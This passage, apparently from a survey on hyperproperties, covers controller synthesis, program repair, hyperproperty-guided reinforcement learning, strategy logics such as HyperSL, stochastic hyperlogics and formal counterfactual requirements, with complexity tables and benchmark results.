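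This system can be treated as a plant in which the environment picks the secret through uncontrollable transitions and the system picks the output through controllable ones. After secret 1 there is only one transition, which the controller must keep. After secret 0 the controller can keep both outputs, only output 0 or only output 1. Keeping both leaves the violation in place, and keeping only output 0 makes it worse, because the output then always equals the secret. Keeping only output 1 is therefore the only option that meets the hyperproperty.

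The drawback of this repair is that the output no longer carries any information. If the designers also require that some run show output 0, no controller exists for this plant.

### Uncontrollable moves as witnesses

A plant's environment is its set of uncontrollable transitions, with no strategy or probabilities. As in synthesis from a formula, existential quantifiers can use these transitions too, so a witness run may depend on which of them happen to occur.

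This is often acceptable for secrecy, because an onlooker can't rule out a matching run that the environment could have produced. It is less acceptable when the requirement is that the system be able to do something, such as shut down, because the environment may not make the moves the system needs. Such a requirement is better written in HyperATL\*.

Even for secrecy, the result depends on how accurate the plant is. Modellers often include environment moves they are unsure of, to be safe. These extra moves make universal requirements harder to meet but existential ones easier. Suppose the three-run plant also includes an uncontrollable hardware fault that can turn the output to 0 when the secret is 1. The plant now has the missing run, and GNI holds without any deletion. But if the fault never occurs in practice, output 0 still reveals that the secret is 0. A designer can stop the faulty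 run from counting as a witness here by labelling the fault and requiring the witness to be fault-free whenever the two given runs are.

The main example of Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner relies on uncontrollable moves in a reasonable way. A sends B a message. B should receive proof that it came from A, and A should receive proof that B got it. A trusted third party, T, can pass on messages and proofs. Only T's moves are controllable. The formula begins ∃π. ∀π′ and has two parts:

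- On π, the message and both proofs arrive.
- If A or B acts on π′ exactly as on π, then either both proofs arrive on π′ or neither does, whatever the other party does.

The run π requires A and B to cooperate, which T can't force them to do. This is unavoidable, since no protocol can deliver a message that A never sends. The second part protects an honest party from a dishonest one. It excludes a T that gives B the proof of origin before getting B's receipt, because B could then quit without sending the receipt.

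The formula also allows a strange solution in which A sends the message directly to B and T then hands out both proofs, although T received nothing. Because this plant is a tree, each state corresponds to one complete history, so the deletions can depend on events that T can't observe. To exclude such solutions, Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner add a ∀∀ formula that requires T to act the same way on any two runs on which it receives the same messages.

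Supervisory control, an older field that also restricts given systems, builds this limit into its definition of a controller. A supervisor chooses which events to allow based on the events it has observed so far, so it has memory but limited information. *On Prediction-Based Properties of Discrete-Event Systems* (2025) studies how to construct such supervisors for requirements on what an observer can predict, and also requires that the controlled system never get stuck. The two approaches share some requirements. For example, *A Unified Framework for Verification of Observational Properties for Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2022) expresses three kinds of opacity from this field in HyperLTL.

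### What the search costs

The table gives the complexity of the controller problem in the size of the plant, for a fixed formula. Every problem is complete for the class shown. Branches can rejoin in an acyclic plant but not in a tree, and the only loops in an acyclic plant are at final states. L and NL are the classes of problems solvable in logarithmic memory by deterministic and nondeterministic algorithms, respectively. Σ₂ᵖ is one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy, and higher indices denote higher levels.

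| Formulas | Tree | Acyclic | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∃\* | L | NL | NL |
| two or more ∀, no ∃ | NP | NP | NP |
| ∀∃\* | P | Σ₂ᵖ | PSPACE |
| ∀∀∃, such as GNI | NP | Σ₂ᵖ | PSPACE |
| k ≥ 2 alternations, starting with ∀ | NP | Σₖ₊₁ᵖ | (k − 1)-EXPSPACE |

For ∀∃ formulas on general plants, finding a controller is in the same complexity class as model checking. An algorithm can guess a restricted version of the plant and model-check it, and the check determines the overall complexity. The problem is also at least as hard as model checking, because if every transition is uncontrollable, the only candidate is the plant itself.

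On trees, checking takes only logarithmic memory, so the search is the hard part. For ∀π. ∃π′. ψ a simple procedure is enough:

1. Mark every leaf. Each leaf stands for one run.
2. For each marked leaf, look for a marked leaf whose run can be its witness. If there is none, remove the mark.
3. Repeat step 2 until no more marks disappear, then delete the unmarked branches.

Several rounds may be needed because a leaf that loses its mark may have been the witness for another leaf. If the formula can hold only when some uncontrollable transition is removed, no controller exists.

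The procedure never has to undo a deletion. If two sets of runs both satisfy a formula with a single ∀ followed by ∃s, so does their union, because every run keeps its witness. A union can violate GNI even when both sets satisfy it. The run with secret 0 and output 0 satisfies GNI on its own, as does the run with secret 1 and output 1, but together they violate it. Combining two restricted versions of an acyclic plant can also violate a ∀∃ formula that both satisfy, because it can create runs that follow one version up to a shared state and the other from there on, and these new runs may have no witness.

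Two universal quantifiers make the problem NP-hard even on trees. The proof is a reduction from 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of truth values satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". The environment picks a clause, which has a branch for each of its three parts, and the controller must keep at least one of these branches. A branch for xᵢ has the label pos at a step reserved for i, and a branch for "not xᵢ" has the label neg at that step. The formula ∀π. ∀π′. G ¬(pos_π ∧ neg_π′) forbids keeping both a branch for xᵢ and a branch for "not xᵢ", even in different clauses. A controller therefore exists exactly when one choice of truth values satisfies all the clauses.

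### Repairing programs

*Program Repair for Hyperproperties* (Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner, 2021) studies the same problem with every transition controllable. The results in the table stay the same except for formulas with only universal quantifiers, where the complexity falls from NP to L on trees and to NL on acyclic systems. For these formulas, as with satisfiability, it is enough to search for a single run, but a system with one run is rarely useful. A repair can also make the three-run system satisfy GNI by deleting secret 1 altogether, which leaves nothing to hide. Uncontrollable transitions rule out such repairs.

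Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner's example is a leak in the conference management system EDAS. Authors saw the status "Pending" until the official notification, but another column showed whether their paper had a slot in a session, and only accepted papers had one. In Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner's program, the condition for showing the slot is left open, and the repair chooses it. Showing the slot whenever the paper has one leaks the decision, but also requiring that the authors have been notified prevents the leak.

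*Syntax-Guided Automated Program Repair for Hyperproperties* (Beutner, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) extends repair to programs with infinitely many states. The method accepts any order of quantifiers, provided the body is a safety property. The user marks suspicious expressions, and a solver searches for replacements. Unlike deletion, a replacement can create runs that the original program lacked, so it can supply a missing witness.

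The first repair for a version of the EDAS leak replaced every decision with "Reject". This satisfies the secrecy formula but makes the program useless. One remedy is to allow changes only to runs that take part in a violation, but Beutner and colleagues point out that this has no clear meaning once the formula contains an existential quantifier. In the three-run system, for instance, one could attribute the violation to the run with output 0, the run with secret 1, or the absence of a fourth run.

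Their alternative works for all formulas. Each new repair must preserve the original output on every input where the previous repair did, and on at least one more. In the EDAS example, the second repair replaced the decision with "Reject" only while reviewing was still in progress. The third replaced it only if reviewing was still in progress and the decision was "Accept".

### Learning policies from formulas

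All these methods need a model of the system. Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2025), in *HypRL*, use reinforcement learning for systems whose transition probabilities are unknown. Each run variable in the formula stands for the behaviour of one agent, and the aim is to find policies that make the formula true with the highest possible probability. In one task, two agents on a grid must reach their goals without colliding:

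∀π. ∃π′. F goal1_π ∧ F goal2_π′ ∧ G (position_π ≠ position_π′)

HypRL first replaces the existential quantifier with a function that computes the second agent's behaviour from the first agent's. During a run, this function can use only what the first agent has done so far, as the verifier does in the model-checking game. HypRL then turns the rest of the formula into a score. Reaching a goal scores 1 minus the distance to it, and avoiding a collision scores the distance between the agents minus 1. "And" and "always" take the lowest of the scores they combine, while "or" and "eventually" take the highest. A standard learning algorithm uses the resulting score as its reward.

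Here ∀ has a weaker meaning than in a plant, because it ranges over the runs that the first agent's policy produces, and HypRL trains that policy together with the second agent's. The first agent therefore cooperates with the second, and the result gives little evidence about what would happen if the first agent behaved differently.

Hsu and colleagues compared HypRL with ordinary learning and with a shield, a separately designed component that blocks unsafe actions. All three used the CQ-learning algorithm. HypRL began with a ∀∀ version of the formula and switched to ∀∃ once the agents took each other into account. The table gives average steps and collisions after 1,000 training episodes on four maps.

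| Map | Ordinary: steps / collisions | Shield: steps / collisions | HypRL: steps / collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 27.95 / 0.19 | 17.4 / 0.00 | 7.58 / 0.25 |
| Pentagon | 36.46 / 0.28 | 75.2 / 0.00 | 11.90 / 0.53 |
| SUNY | 11.99 / 0.01 | 11.50 / 0.00 | 12.48 / 0.00 |
| MIT | 41.28 / 0.20 | 33.46 / 0.00 | 23.20 / 0.00 |

HypRL was the fastest on three maps. The formula forbids every collision, but agents trained with HypRL still collided on ISR and Pentagon, about as often as agents trained with ordinary learning, given the large standard errors. The shield prevented all collisions, although on Pentagon agents took over six times as many steps with it as with HypRL.

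In another task, a firefighting agent and a medical agent must stay close together, and the medic may enter a burning cell only after the firefighter has put out the fire. On a 3 × 3 grid, HypRL's agents needed about 144 steps to rescue all the victims, compared with 787 for agents trained with a hand-written reward. On a 5 × 5 grid, HypRL's agents needed about 8,058 steps, while the hand-written reward produced no successful policy within 10,000 steps.

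Hsu and colleagues prove that an optimal network gives policies with the highest possible probability of satisfying the formula. They don't prove that training finds such a network, and the highest possible probability may itself be below 1. The proof also equates satisfying the formula with reaching the maximum score, whereas training maximises the expected score, which can favour a policy that sometimes violates the formula. For example, a policy that always scores 0.2 never violates the formula, but one that scores 1 nine times out of ten and −1 otherwise has a higher average, even though it violates the formula one time in ten. Training therefore doesn't guarantee that a policy satisfies the formula, and anyone who needs a guarantee has to model check the policy against a model of the environment.

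HypRL requires agents to see the complete state. *HyPOLE* (Rafieioskouei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its agents train with shared information but act on their own observations. An agent whose behaviour must match another's can no longer see the other agent's run, so a second network predicts it.

An example in the paper shows why the prediction matters. A firefighter and a medic each have two possible runs, and they must stay within range of each other until the firefighter reaches a certain cell. One of the medic's runs works with both of the firefighter's, so the ∀∃ formula holds with probability 1. For the ∀∀ version, the probability is only 0.75, because one of the four pairs of runs fails. But the ∀∃ formula requires only that the medic have a suitable run, so the two may still lose contact if the medic takes the other one.

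In combat scenarios from the video game StarCraft II, agents trained by HyPOLE with a ∀∀ formula won up to about 60 per cent of battles on corridor, one of the hardest maps. Agents trained by the same learning algorithm with its usual reward won under 5 per cent. Replacing ∀∀ with ∀∃ improved results further in some other scenarios. In one wildfire scenario, for example, training converged after 500,000 steps instead of 800,000.

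The results depend heavily on the formula. When Rafieioskouei and colleagues removed the part that encourages agents to shoot at enemies, the win rate fell to almost zero. The guarantee also requires more assumptions than HypRL's. Training must find an optimal joint value function that splits into separate choices for each agent, the method must infer the true run from observations during training, and the second network must accurately predict the other agents' runs.

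For continuous systems with a known model, such as robots, *Task and Motion Planning of Dynamic Systems using Hyperproperties* (2025) offers a stronger guarantee. Its algorithm uses counterexamples to rule out candidate controllers, and it either returns a correct controller or reports that none exists. But if there are infinitely many possible control inputs, it needs a limit on the number of attempts and may stop without an answer.

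## Named strategies, limited observation and probability

Each HyperATL\* quantifier introduces new strategies, every agent sees the complete state, and a run counts as possible however unlikely it is. A HyperATL\* formula therefore can't reuse a strategy in a second run, limit what an agent sees, or compare how likely two outcomes are. Later logics add these abilities, but most of them lose decidability as a result.

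### Agents that share a strategy

*On Alternating-Time Temporal Logic, Hyperproperties, and Strategy Sharing* presents HyperATL\*_S, a small extension that lets a quantifier carry a sharing constraint. The constraint ξ in ⟨⟨A⟩⟩_ξ π is a set of pairs of agents, and the agents in each pair must use the same strategy on π. Both agents in a pair must be in the coalition A, or both outside it.

The same paper uses HyperATL\*'s quantifiers to compare coalitions. It writes ⟦B⟧π. φ when, whatever strategies the agents in B choose, some outcome π satisfies φ. Coalition A can reach a goal g strictly sooner than coalition B if

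⟨⟨A⟩⟩π. ⟦B⟧π′. ¬g_π′ U (¬g_π′ ∧ g_π)

On every outcome π of A's strategies, g eventually occurs. Whatever B does, there is an outcome π′ on which g has not occurred by the time it occurs on π, so B can't guarantee reaching g that early. The Shapley value is based on comparisons of this kind. It measures an agent's contribution by what coalitions achieve with and without it.

In the paper's example, a scheduler grants or refuses work at each step, and each of two workers requests work or doesn't. If the scheduler grants work, it starts at the next step when both workers request it, and one step after that when only one does. Together, the three agents can start work at step 1. The scheduler and the first worker can guarantee only step 2, because the second worker may not make a request. The formula is therefore true when A contains all three agents and B only the scheduler and the first worker.

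That formula needs no sharing. With sharing, a designer can ask whether a team of robots loses time by using one strategy for all of them:

⟨⟨A⟩⟩_ξ π. ⟦A⟧π′. ¬g_π′ U g_π

Here ξ contains every pair of agents in A. The formula requires the robots to reach g with a common strategy at least as early as they could guarantee with separate ones.

Robots that share a strategy always make the same move at the same time, because they all see the same history of complete states. If the moves are compass directions, two such robots on opposite sides of a target can't approach it together. Installing the same program on robots that each react to their own sensors is a different requirement, which involves limits on what each robot sees.

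Model checking stays decidable. The algorithm for HyperATL\* combines the possible next states with "or" and "and", and it now leaves out every combination in which agents that share a strategy make different moves. With n nested quantifiers, the running time is bounded by a tower of 2n exponentials.

However, a sharing constraint applies within a single quantifier, so it can make two agents use the same strategy on π but can't make an agent reuse its strategy from π on π′.

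### Strategies with names

Beutner and Finkbeiner (2024), in *Hyper Strategy Logic*, removed this limit by giving strategies their own variables. Their logic, HyperSL, extends strategy logic, which already had such variables but could evaluate only one run at a time. HyperSL has the following grammar.

φ ::= ∀x. φ | ∃x. φ | ψ[π₁ : p₁, …, πₘ : pₘ]

ψ ::= a_π | φ_π | ¬ψ | ψ ∧ ψ | X ψ | ψ U ψ

The variable x stands for a strategy. Each p is a strategy profile, which assigns a strategy variable to every agent. This leaves no choices open, so a profile produces exactly one run. The formula ψ compares the runs from all the profiles, as the body of a HyperLTL formula would. The form φ_π evaluates φ anew from the current state of π.

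HyperATL\* can't express that an agent N has a single strategy under which the output never depends on the secret. In HyperSL, with N's strategy listed first and that of the secret user H second, this is

∃x. ∀y. ∀z. G (o_π ↔ o_π′) [π : (x, y), π′ : (x, z)]

N uses x on both runs, while H may behave differently on each. If the designer also requires N to repeat the secret one step later, the formula correctly becomes false, whereas its HyperATL\* counterpart was true.

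### An equilibrium in which nobody could arrive sooner

In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. Strategy logic can express this for all-or-nothing goals: if an agent reaches its goal after deviating, it must also reach it without deviating. But if agents care about when they reach their goals, a formula has to compare two runs step by step. For two agents with goals g1 and g2, HyperSL can require

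∃x₁. ∃x₂. ∀y. ((¬g1_π₁ W g1_π) ∧ (¬g2_π₂ W g2_π)) [π : (x₁, x₂), π₁ : (y, x₂), π₂ : (x₁, y)]

Both agents keep their strategies on π. Only agent 1 deviates on π₁, and only agent 2 deviates on π₂. The part ¬g1_π₁ W g1_π means that g1 does not occur on π₁ before it occurs on π, and if it never occurs on π, it never occurs on π₁ either. So agent 1 can't reach its goal sooner by deviating, and the other part requires the same for agent 2.

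Suppose two robots must pass through a narrow doorway. Each decides at the start whether to go or wait, and nothing they do later matters.

| Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 1 arrives | Robot 2 arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| go | go | step 3 | step 3 |
| go | wait | step 1 | step 2 |
| wait | go | step 2 | step 1 |
| wait | wait | step 3 | step 3 |

If one robot goes and the other waits, neither gains by deviating, because a robot that switched would not arrive until step 3. If both go, either could arrive at step 2 by waiting. If both wait, either could arrive at step 1 by going. The formula is therefore true, and the two equilibria are the combinations in which one robot goes and the other waits. The all-or-nothing version would accept all four combinations, since both robots always arrive.

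The same construction works for criteria other than arrival time, as long as an LTL formula over two runs can express that an agent prefers one to the other.

### Why model checking becomes undecidable

Naming strategies brings back the synthesis problem that HyperATL\* avoids. In a game where one agent freely picks the inputs and another the outputs, the formula

∃x. ∀y. ∀z. ψ [π : (x, y), π′ : (x, z)]

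is true exactly when some system, here x, realizes ∀π. ∀π′. ψ. No algorithm can decide this for every ψ, so model checking for all of HyperSL is undecidable.

A formula can cause the same difficulty without using any strategy twice:

∃x. ∃y. ∀z. ∀w. ψ [π : (x, z), π′ : (y, w)]

Here x's choices cannot depend on π′, and y's cannot depend on π, although ψ relates the two runs. This is Pnueli and Rosner's undecidable problem of two processes with different inputs.

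### One block of strategies for each run

In the second formula, the strategies for π and π′ alternate in the quantifier prefix. Beutner and Finkbeiner obtain a decidable fragment, HyperSL[SPE] (for "single path elimination"), by forbidding this. The prefix must split into consecutive blocks, one for each run, and the profile for a run may use only strategies from that run's block. The algorithm can then eliminate one run at a time and discard its strategies. Beutner and Finkbeiner show that model checking is undecidable in general if the order of the variables doesn't allow such a grouping. Any larger decidable fragment must also restrict the body of the formula.

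Within a block, the quantifiers may come in any order. This makes the fragment more expressive than HyperATL\*, where one coalition's strategies always come first and everyone else's follow. In one of Beutner and Finkbeiner's examples, a robot wants to reach a goal, an adversary pushes it around, and a third agent represents chance:

∃x. ∀y. ∃z. ∀u. ∀v. ∀w. (¬goal_π′ U goal_π) [π : (x, y, z), π′ : (u, v, w)]

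The robot needs a strategy x such that, whatever the adversary does, favourable chance events can bring it to the goal at least as early as on any run of the system. The first three quantifiers form the block for π, and the last three form the block for π′.

The algorithm eliminates π using the same kind of automaton as for HyperATL\*. At each step, the automaton joins the possible next states by "or" over the robot's moves, then "and" over the adversary's, then "or" over the moves of chance. Choosing moves step by step is enough because all the strategies in a block affect the same run. For m blocks, model checking takes time bounded by a tower of 2m exponentials, and the problem is (2m − 1)-EXPSPACE-hard.

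The restriction rules out using the same strategy on more than one run, which is the main reason for naming strategies. In the equilibrium formula, x₂ appears on both π and π₁, so it can't belong to the block of a single run. The formula about N's output also uses x on two runs. These requirements can therefore be expressed in HyperSL but not in its decidable fragment.

### What HyMASMC checked

Beutner and Finkbeiner built the tool HyMASMC for HyperATL\*_S and later extended it to HyperSL[SPE]. It was the first tool to check strategic hyperproperties whose quantifiers don't all fit in one pair of brackets, including those that compare coalitions.

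They first compared it with MCMAS-SL[1G], an existing tool for strategy logic, under a one-hour time limit. The comparison used a requirement about single runs, that a scheduler must keep any of n processes from waiting forever.

| Processes | States | Reachable states | MCMAS-SL[1G], seconds | HyMASMC, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 432 | 21 | 6.71 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 2,592 | 49 | 313.7 | 24.5 |
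| 5 | 15,552 | 113 | none | 332.1 |

Comparing runs added little to these times. In *On Alternating-Time Temporal Logic, Hyperproperties, and Strategy Sharing*, checking whether one coalition can reach a state sooner than another took 29.5 seconds on average for the model with four processes, compared with 24.3 seconds for the single-run requirement.

That paper also tested for "good-enough" strategies, which have to succeed only where success is possible:

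⟨⟨A⟩⟩π. ∀π′. (G (in_π ↔ in_π′) ∧ F g_π′) → F g_π

If any run with the same inputs reaches g, the run under A's strategy must reach it too. The agent is therefore not at fault when no run with those inputs reaches g. The check took under a second on average for most models, and about 25 seconds for the scheduler with four processes.

For HyperSL[SPE], Beutner and Finkbeiner generated random formulas with up to four blocks for nine published models. Average times ranged from 0.3 to 32.6 seconds on eight of them. The ninth, with about 15,000 states, was too large. Beutner and Finkbeiner don't claim that all these formulas express realistic requirements for the models, so the results mainly concern speed.

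The robot example was harder. Random instances with 40 states took 14.2 seconds on average, and those with 110 states took 104.6 seconds. At 120 states, the tool exceeded its two-minute limit. The times grew roughly with the square of the number of states, much more slowly than the worst case, but the systems were very small.

### Limited observation is itself a hyperproperty

In HyperATL\*, the formula for nondeducibility on strategies is too strict because the secret user's strategy can depend on a bit that the user can't see. HyperSL also allows such strategies by default, but a HyperSL formula can exclude them.

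To describe what an agent sees, we specify which states look the same to it. A strategy respects this limit if it makes the same move after any two histories that look the same at every step. This condition compares two histories, so it is a hyperproperty. For agent i with strategy x, Beutner and Finkbeiner express it by taking two runs on which i uses x and the other agents use any strategies at all, and requiring

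(X same) W ¬alike

The abbreviation "alike" means that the current states of the two runs look the same to the agent, and "same" means that the agent's latest move was the same on both. As long as the runs have looked alike, the agent's next move must be the same on both. Once they look different, its moves may differ.

The formula can refer only to labels, so the game structure must be modified to give every state a unique combination of labels and to record the moves that led to it. Recording the moves of three agents with four possible moves each can make the structure 64 times as large.

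If obs(x) is the condition that strategy x respects the limited view, then "some strategy with this limited view" is written ∃x. obs(x) ∧ …, and "every such strategy" is written ∀x. obs(x) → …. HyperSL can therefore express Wittbold and Johnson's definition of nondeducibility by quantifying only over the strategies of H that respect H's limited view.

### Two logics that encode each other

Strategy logic with imperfect information also limits what agents see, but it attaches a fixed view to each strategy quantifier and evaluates one run at a time. It can be translated into HyperSL using the obs formula. Since model checking is undecidable for this logic, the translation gives another proof that it is undecidable for HyperSL.

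In 2025, Beutner and Finkbeiner proved that a translation in the opposite direction exists too. It puts all the runs of a HyperSL formula into a single run of a larger game structure:

1. Make one copy of the game structure for each run variable, and let the copies advance together. Each agent has a separate representative in every copy.
2. Let each representative see only its own copy.
3. Replace each strategy variable x by one variable per copy, and require that these strategies make the same move after the same history.
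4. Replace a_π in the body by the proposition a in the copy for π.

This is self-composition with restricted views. Without step 2, an agent's actions in one run could depend on events in another, which HyperSL doesn't allow. The verification games for longer quantifier prefixes hide later runs from some players for a similar reason.

The result covers formulas with no strategy quantifiers inside temporal operators. Both translations change the system as well as the formula, so they show that each model-checking problem can be translated into the other, but not that every formula of one logic has an equivalent in the other on the same system. The copies also multiply the number of states, so a structure with 1,000 states and a formula with three run variables yield up to a billion states.

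Beutner and Finkbeiner suggest that decidability results and tools for one logic could now help with the other. For future work, they ask how well existing tools for imperfect information handle the translated problems and whether the decidable fragments of HyperSL correspond to interesting classes in the other logic.

### Comparing probabilities

*A Hyperlogic for Strategies in Stochastic Games* (Gerlach, Löding and Ábrahám, 2025) introduces HyperSt², a logic for strategies in games that combine several agents with chance. In a turn-based stochastic game, each state belongs to one agent, who picks an action, and chance then selects the next state with known probabilities. Earlier probabilistic hyperlogics covered simpler systems, with a single decision-maker in HyperPCTL and PHL and only chance in HyperPCTL\*.

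The variables of HyperSt² stand for plays. A play consists of a starting state and a strategy for every agent, so it determines a probability for each set of runs that a formula can describe. The quantifiers ∀s and ∃s choose the starting state of play s. The quantifier ⟨⟨A⟩⟩_s means "there are strategies for the agents in A in play s", and ‖A‖_s means "for all strategies for the agents in A in play s". A quantifier with two plays in its subscript assigns the same strategies in both, so a formula can reuse a strategy, as in HyperSL.

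P(F t_s) is the probability that play s reaches a state labelled t. With this, agent 1 has an optimal strategy for reaching t if

∀s. ∀s′. ⟨⟨1⟩⟩_s ‖1‖_s′ ‖2‖_{s,s′} (init_s ∧ init_s′) → P(F t_s) ≥ P(F t_s′)

Both plays start in the initial state, and agent 2 follows the same strategy in both. Agent 1's strategy in s must be at least as likely to reach t as any alternative in s′, whatever strategy agent 2 uses.

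Many games have no strategy that is optimal in this sense. Suppose agent 1 chooses between two doors. If it chooses the left door, agent 2 decides whether it reaches t, and if it chooses the right door, it reaches t with probability 0.5. The left door is better if agent 2 is helpful, but the right door is better if agent 2 is hostile. The formula is therefore false, although a cautious agent has good reason to choose the right door. If the left door instead led to t with probability 0.7 whatever agent 2 did, choosing it would be optimal and the formula would be true.

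HyperSt² can also express a Nash equilibrium in which no agent can raise its probability of reaching its goal by deviating. On turn-based games without chance, and with strategies that don't randomise, it can express everything that HyperATL\* can, as well as every HyperSL formula that assigns each strategy variable to only one agent.

Whether model checking is decidable depends on which strategies the quantifiers range over.

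| Strategies | Model checking |
|---|---|
| unlimited memory, random choices allowed | undecidable |
| memory up to a fixed limit, random choices allowed | decidable |
| no memory, no random choices | in EXPTIME and PSPACE-hard |
| no memory, no random choices, fixed number of plays | PSPACE-complete |

Without memory or random choices, each agent has finitely many strategies, so an algorithm can try them all and compute the probabilities by solving linear equations. If agents may choose randomly, the probability of each action becomes an unknown real number. With a fixed limit on memory, there are finitely many unknowns, and the question can be written as a formula of real arithmetic, which an algorithm can decide. But the answer concerns only strategies within the limit, and a strategy that is optimal among those without memory may do worse than one with memory.

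### Back to the improbable witness

GNI accepts the xor program even if the hidden bit b is 1 only once in a thousand runs. HyperSt² can state a requirement that rules out the resulting leak. Let H choose the secret h, let chance then pick b, and require

∀s. ∀s′. ‖H‖_s ‖H‖_s′ (init_s ∧ init_s′) → P(F o_s) = P(F o_s′)

The formula requires output 1 to have the same probability whatever H does. With the biased bit, that probability is 0.999 for secret 1 and 0.001 for secret 0, so the formula is false. With a fair coin, it is one half for both secrets, and the formula is true. H may also choose the secret at random, so the formula covers every probability distribution over secrets, as Halpern and O'Neill require.

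The formula compares the probabilities of outputs and does not require a matching run, so for this program it fully resolves the objection that a witness may be improbable. However, using it requires knowing the probability of b. If b depends on a scheduler with unknown behaviour, a designer can model the scheduler as another agent and require secrecy for all its strategies. These strategies can depend on the complete state, including the secret h, so the modelled scheduler may choose b to reveal h. The requirement then fails even if the real scheduler has no access to h.

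The order of events matters for the same reason. If chance picks b before H picks h, H's strategy can depend on b and force either output. The formula is then false even for a fair coin that the real user can't see, so comparing probabilities does not by itself solve the problem of limited observation.

### Common knowledge

A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each level needs another quantifier over runs, and no HyperLTL formula covers them all. Second-order HyperLTL adds quantifiers over sets of runs, so a formula can refer to the smallest set that contains the actual run and, for each run in it, every run that some member of the group can't distinguish from that run. The fact is common knowledge if it holds on every run in this set. Model checking the full logic is as hard as deciding which statements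 of third-order arithmetic are true, where formulas can quantify over numbers, sets of numbers and sets of such sets. *The Complexity of Fragments of Second-Order HyperLTL* (Regaud and Zimmermann, 2025) proves that a fragment limited to smallest sets like this one, built by repeatedly adding runs, is as hard as second-order arithmetic and so still far from decidable. *Complexity of Model Checking Second-Order Hyperproperties on Finite Structures* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Rohde, 2026) shows that the problem becomes decidable if the system is a tree or is acyclic, meaning that it has no loops except at final states. For a fixed formula, checking the full logic takes memory polynomial in the size of a tree and exponential in the size of an acyclic system, while checking the fragment takes polynomial time on trees and exponential time on acyclic systems. Monitoring tools often store recorded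 runs in these forms, so they could check such a record for common knowledge even though no algorithm can do so for every finite system.

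## Writing counterfactual requirements on agents as formulas

People often state requirements on agents as counterfactuals, such as "if the operator had pressed the button, the agent would have stopped" or "if no reviewer had been present, the agent would have acted the same way." A sentence of the form "had X been different, Y" can mean at least four things, and each meaning is expressed by a different formula.

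*Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) describes a simplified hiring process for which the four readings give different answers. In each round, an applicant submits a job (accounting, sales or IT) and a gender, and at the same time a recruiter picks a preferred job and gender. The applicant gets an offer if the choices match. Suppose a woman applied for IT while the recruiter wanted a woman for sales. Would she have got an offer if she had applied for sales?

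Let π be the actual run. Let X be true of a run if a woman applies for sales in that round, and let Y be true if the round ends with an offer.

- **Every such run:** ∀π′. X_π′ → Y_π′. This is false, because the recruiter could have wanted an accountant.
- **Some such run:** ∃π′. X_π′ ∧ Y_π′. This is true, and it would be true whatever the recruiter had actually wanted.
- **The most similar such runs:** Y holds on the runs with X that depart least from π. This is true, because the smallest change leaves the recruiter's preference as it was.
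- **Some agent could have ensured it:** ⟨⟨applicant⟩⟩π′. X_π′ ∧ Y_π′. This is false, because she has to apply without knowing the preference.

A requirement on the whole system puts ∀π in front, which gives the patterns in the table.

| Reading | Pattern | Recruiter wanted a woman for sales | Recruiter wanted a woman for accounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| every such run | ∀π. ∀π′ | false | false |
| some such run | ∀π. ∃π′ | true | true |
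| most similar runs | ∀π. ∃π′. ∀π″ | true | false |
| an agent could ensure it | ∀π. ⟨⟨A⟩⟩π′ | false | false |

"Every such run" and "could ensure it" give the same results in this table only because X determines the whole application. If the recruiter announced the preference first, the applicant could ensure an offer by matching it, even though most other applications would still fail.

The other three readings are equivalent once the formula fixes everything else. If π′ must match π in the recruiter's choices and in the applications in all other rounds, only one alternative run remains, so "every", "some" and "most similar" all refer to it.

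### The most similar runs

The philosopher David Lewis analysed counterfactuals in terms of similarity between possible worlds. *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2023) applies this analysis to runs. The notation π₁ ≤ π₂ means that π₁ is at least as similar to the actual run π as π₂ is. Under a common definition, π₁ ≤ π₂ holds if every change from π to π₁ is also a change from π to π₂.

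It would be simplest to find the closest runs with X and check Y on them, but there may be no closest run. In Finkbeiner and Siber's example, an elevator with three floors goes up, down, up, down forever. Consider the claim that if it had moved only down from some point on, it would eventually have stayed at the bottom. A run that goes down from the start satisfies the premise. A run that keeps the first two original moves is closer, one that keeps the first four is closer still, and so on without end. Lewis's definition of "would" therefore looks for a threshold run π₁, beyond which every closer run with X also has Y:

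(∀π₁. ¬X_π₁) ∨ ∃π₁. X_π₁ ∧ ∀π₂. (π₂ ≤ π₁ ∧ X_π₂) → Y_π₂

The part before ∨ makes the claim true if no run has X. "Might" is the dual of "would", so "if X, then might Y" means that "if X, then would not Y" is false.

Lewis assumed that of any two worlds, one is at least as close as the other. This can fail when runs are compared by their sets of changes. Take the claim that if the elevator had moved up twice in a row, it would have been at the top at step 2. Changing any single downward move produces two upward moves in a row. Changing the one at step 1 puts the elevator at the top at step 2, but changing the one at step 3 puts it there only at step 4. Neither run is closer than the other, so "would" ought to be false and "might" true. Lewis's formulas give the opposite results, and Finkbeiner and Siber add two operators that give the right ones.

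| Operator | Quantifiers after π | "At the top at step 2" |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis's "would" | ∃∀ | true |
| "universal would" | ∀∃∀ | false |
| Lewis's "might" | ∀∃ | false |
| "existential might" | ∃∀∃ | true |

"Universal would" requires a threshold run on every chain of ever closer runs, whereas Lewis's formula requires only one threshold run. The old and new operators are equivalent when all runs are comparable.

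A requirement that uses "universal would" has the prefix ∀∀∃∀, with two alternations, so checking it can take exponentially more memory than checking GNI. Finkbeiner and Siber prove that a computer can decide whether such a requirement holds on a given run that ends in a repeating loop, and whether any run satisfies it. The second problem is undecidable for hyperlogics with these quantifiers, but here the alternatives come from a fixed set of runs, so it reduces to model checking. For Lewis's original logic, *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (2025) gives a tight complexity bound for checking formulas when a compact description replaces the list of worlds and similarities.

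### Knowing what would have changed the outcome

An applicant who gets no offer may want to know why. Finkbeiner and Siber (2025) treat this as a requirement on the system: whenever there is no offer, the applicant must know of a change that might have led to one.

G (¬offer → ⋁ K_a((α ∧ β) ◇→ offer))

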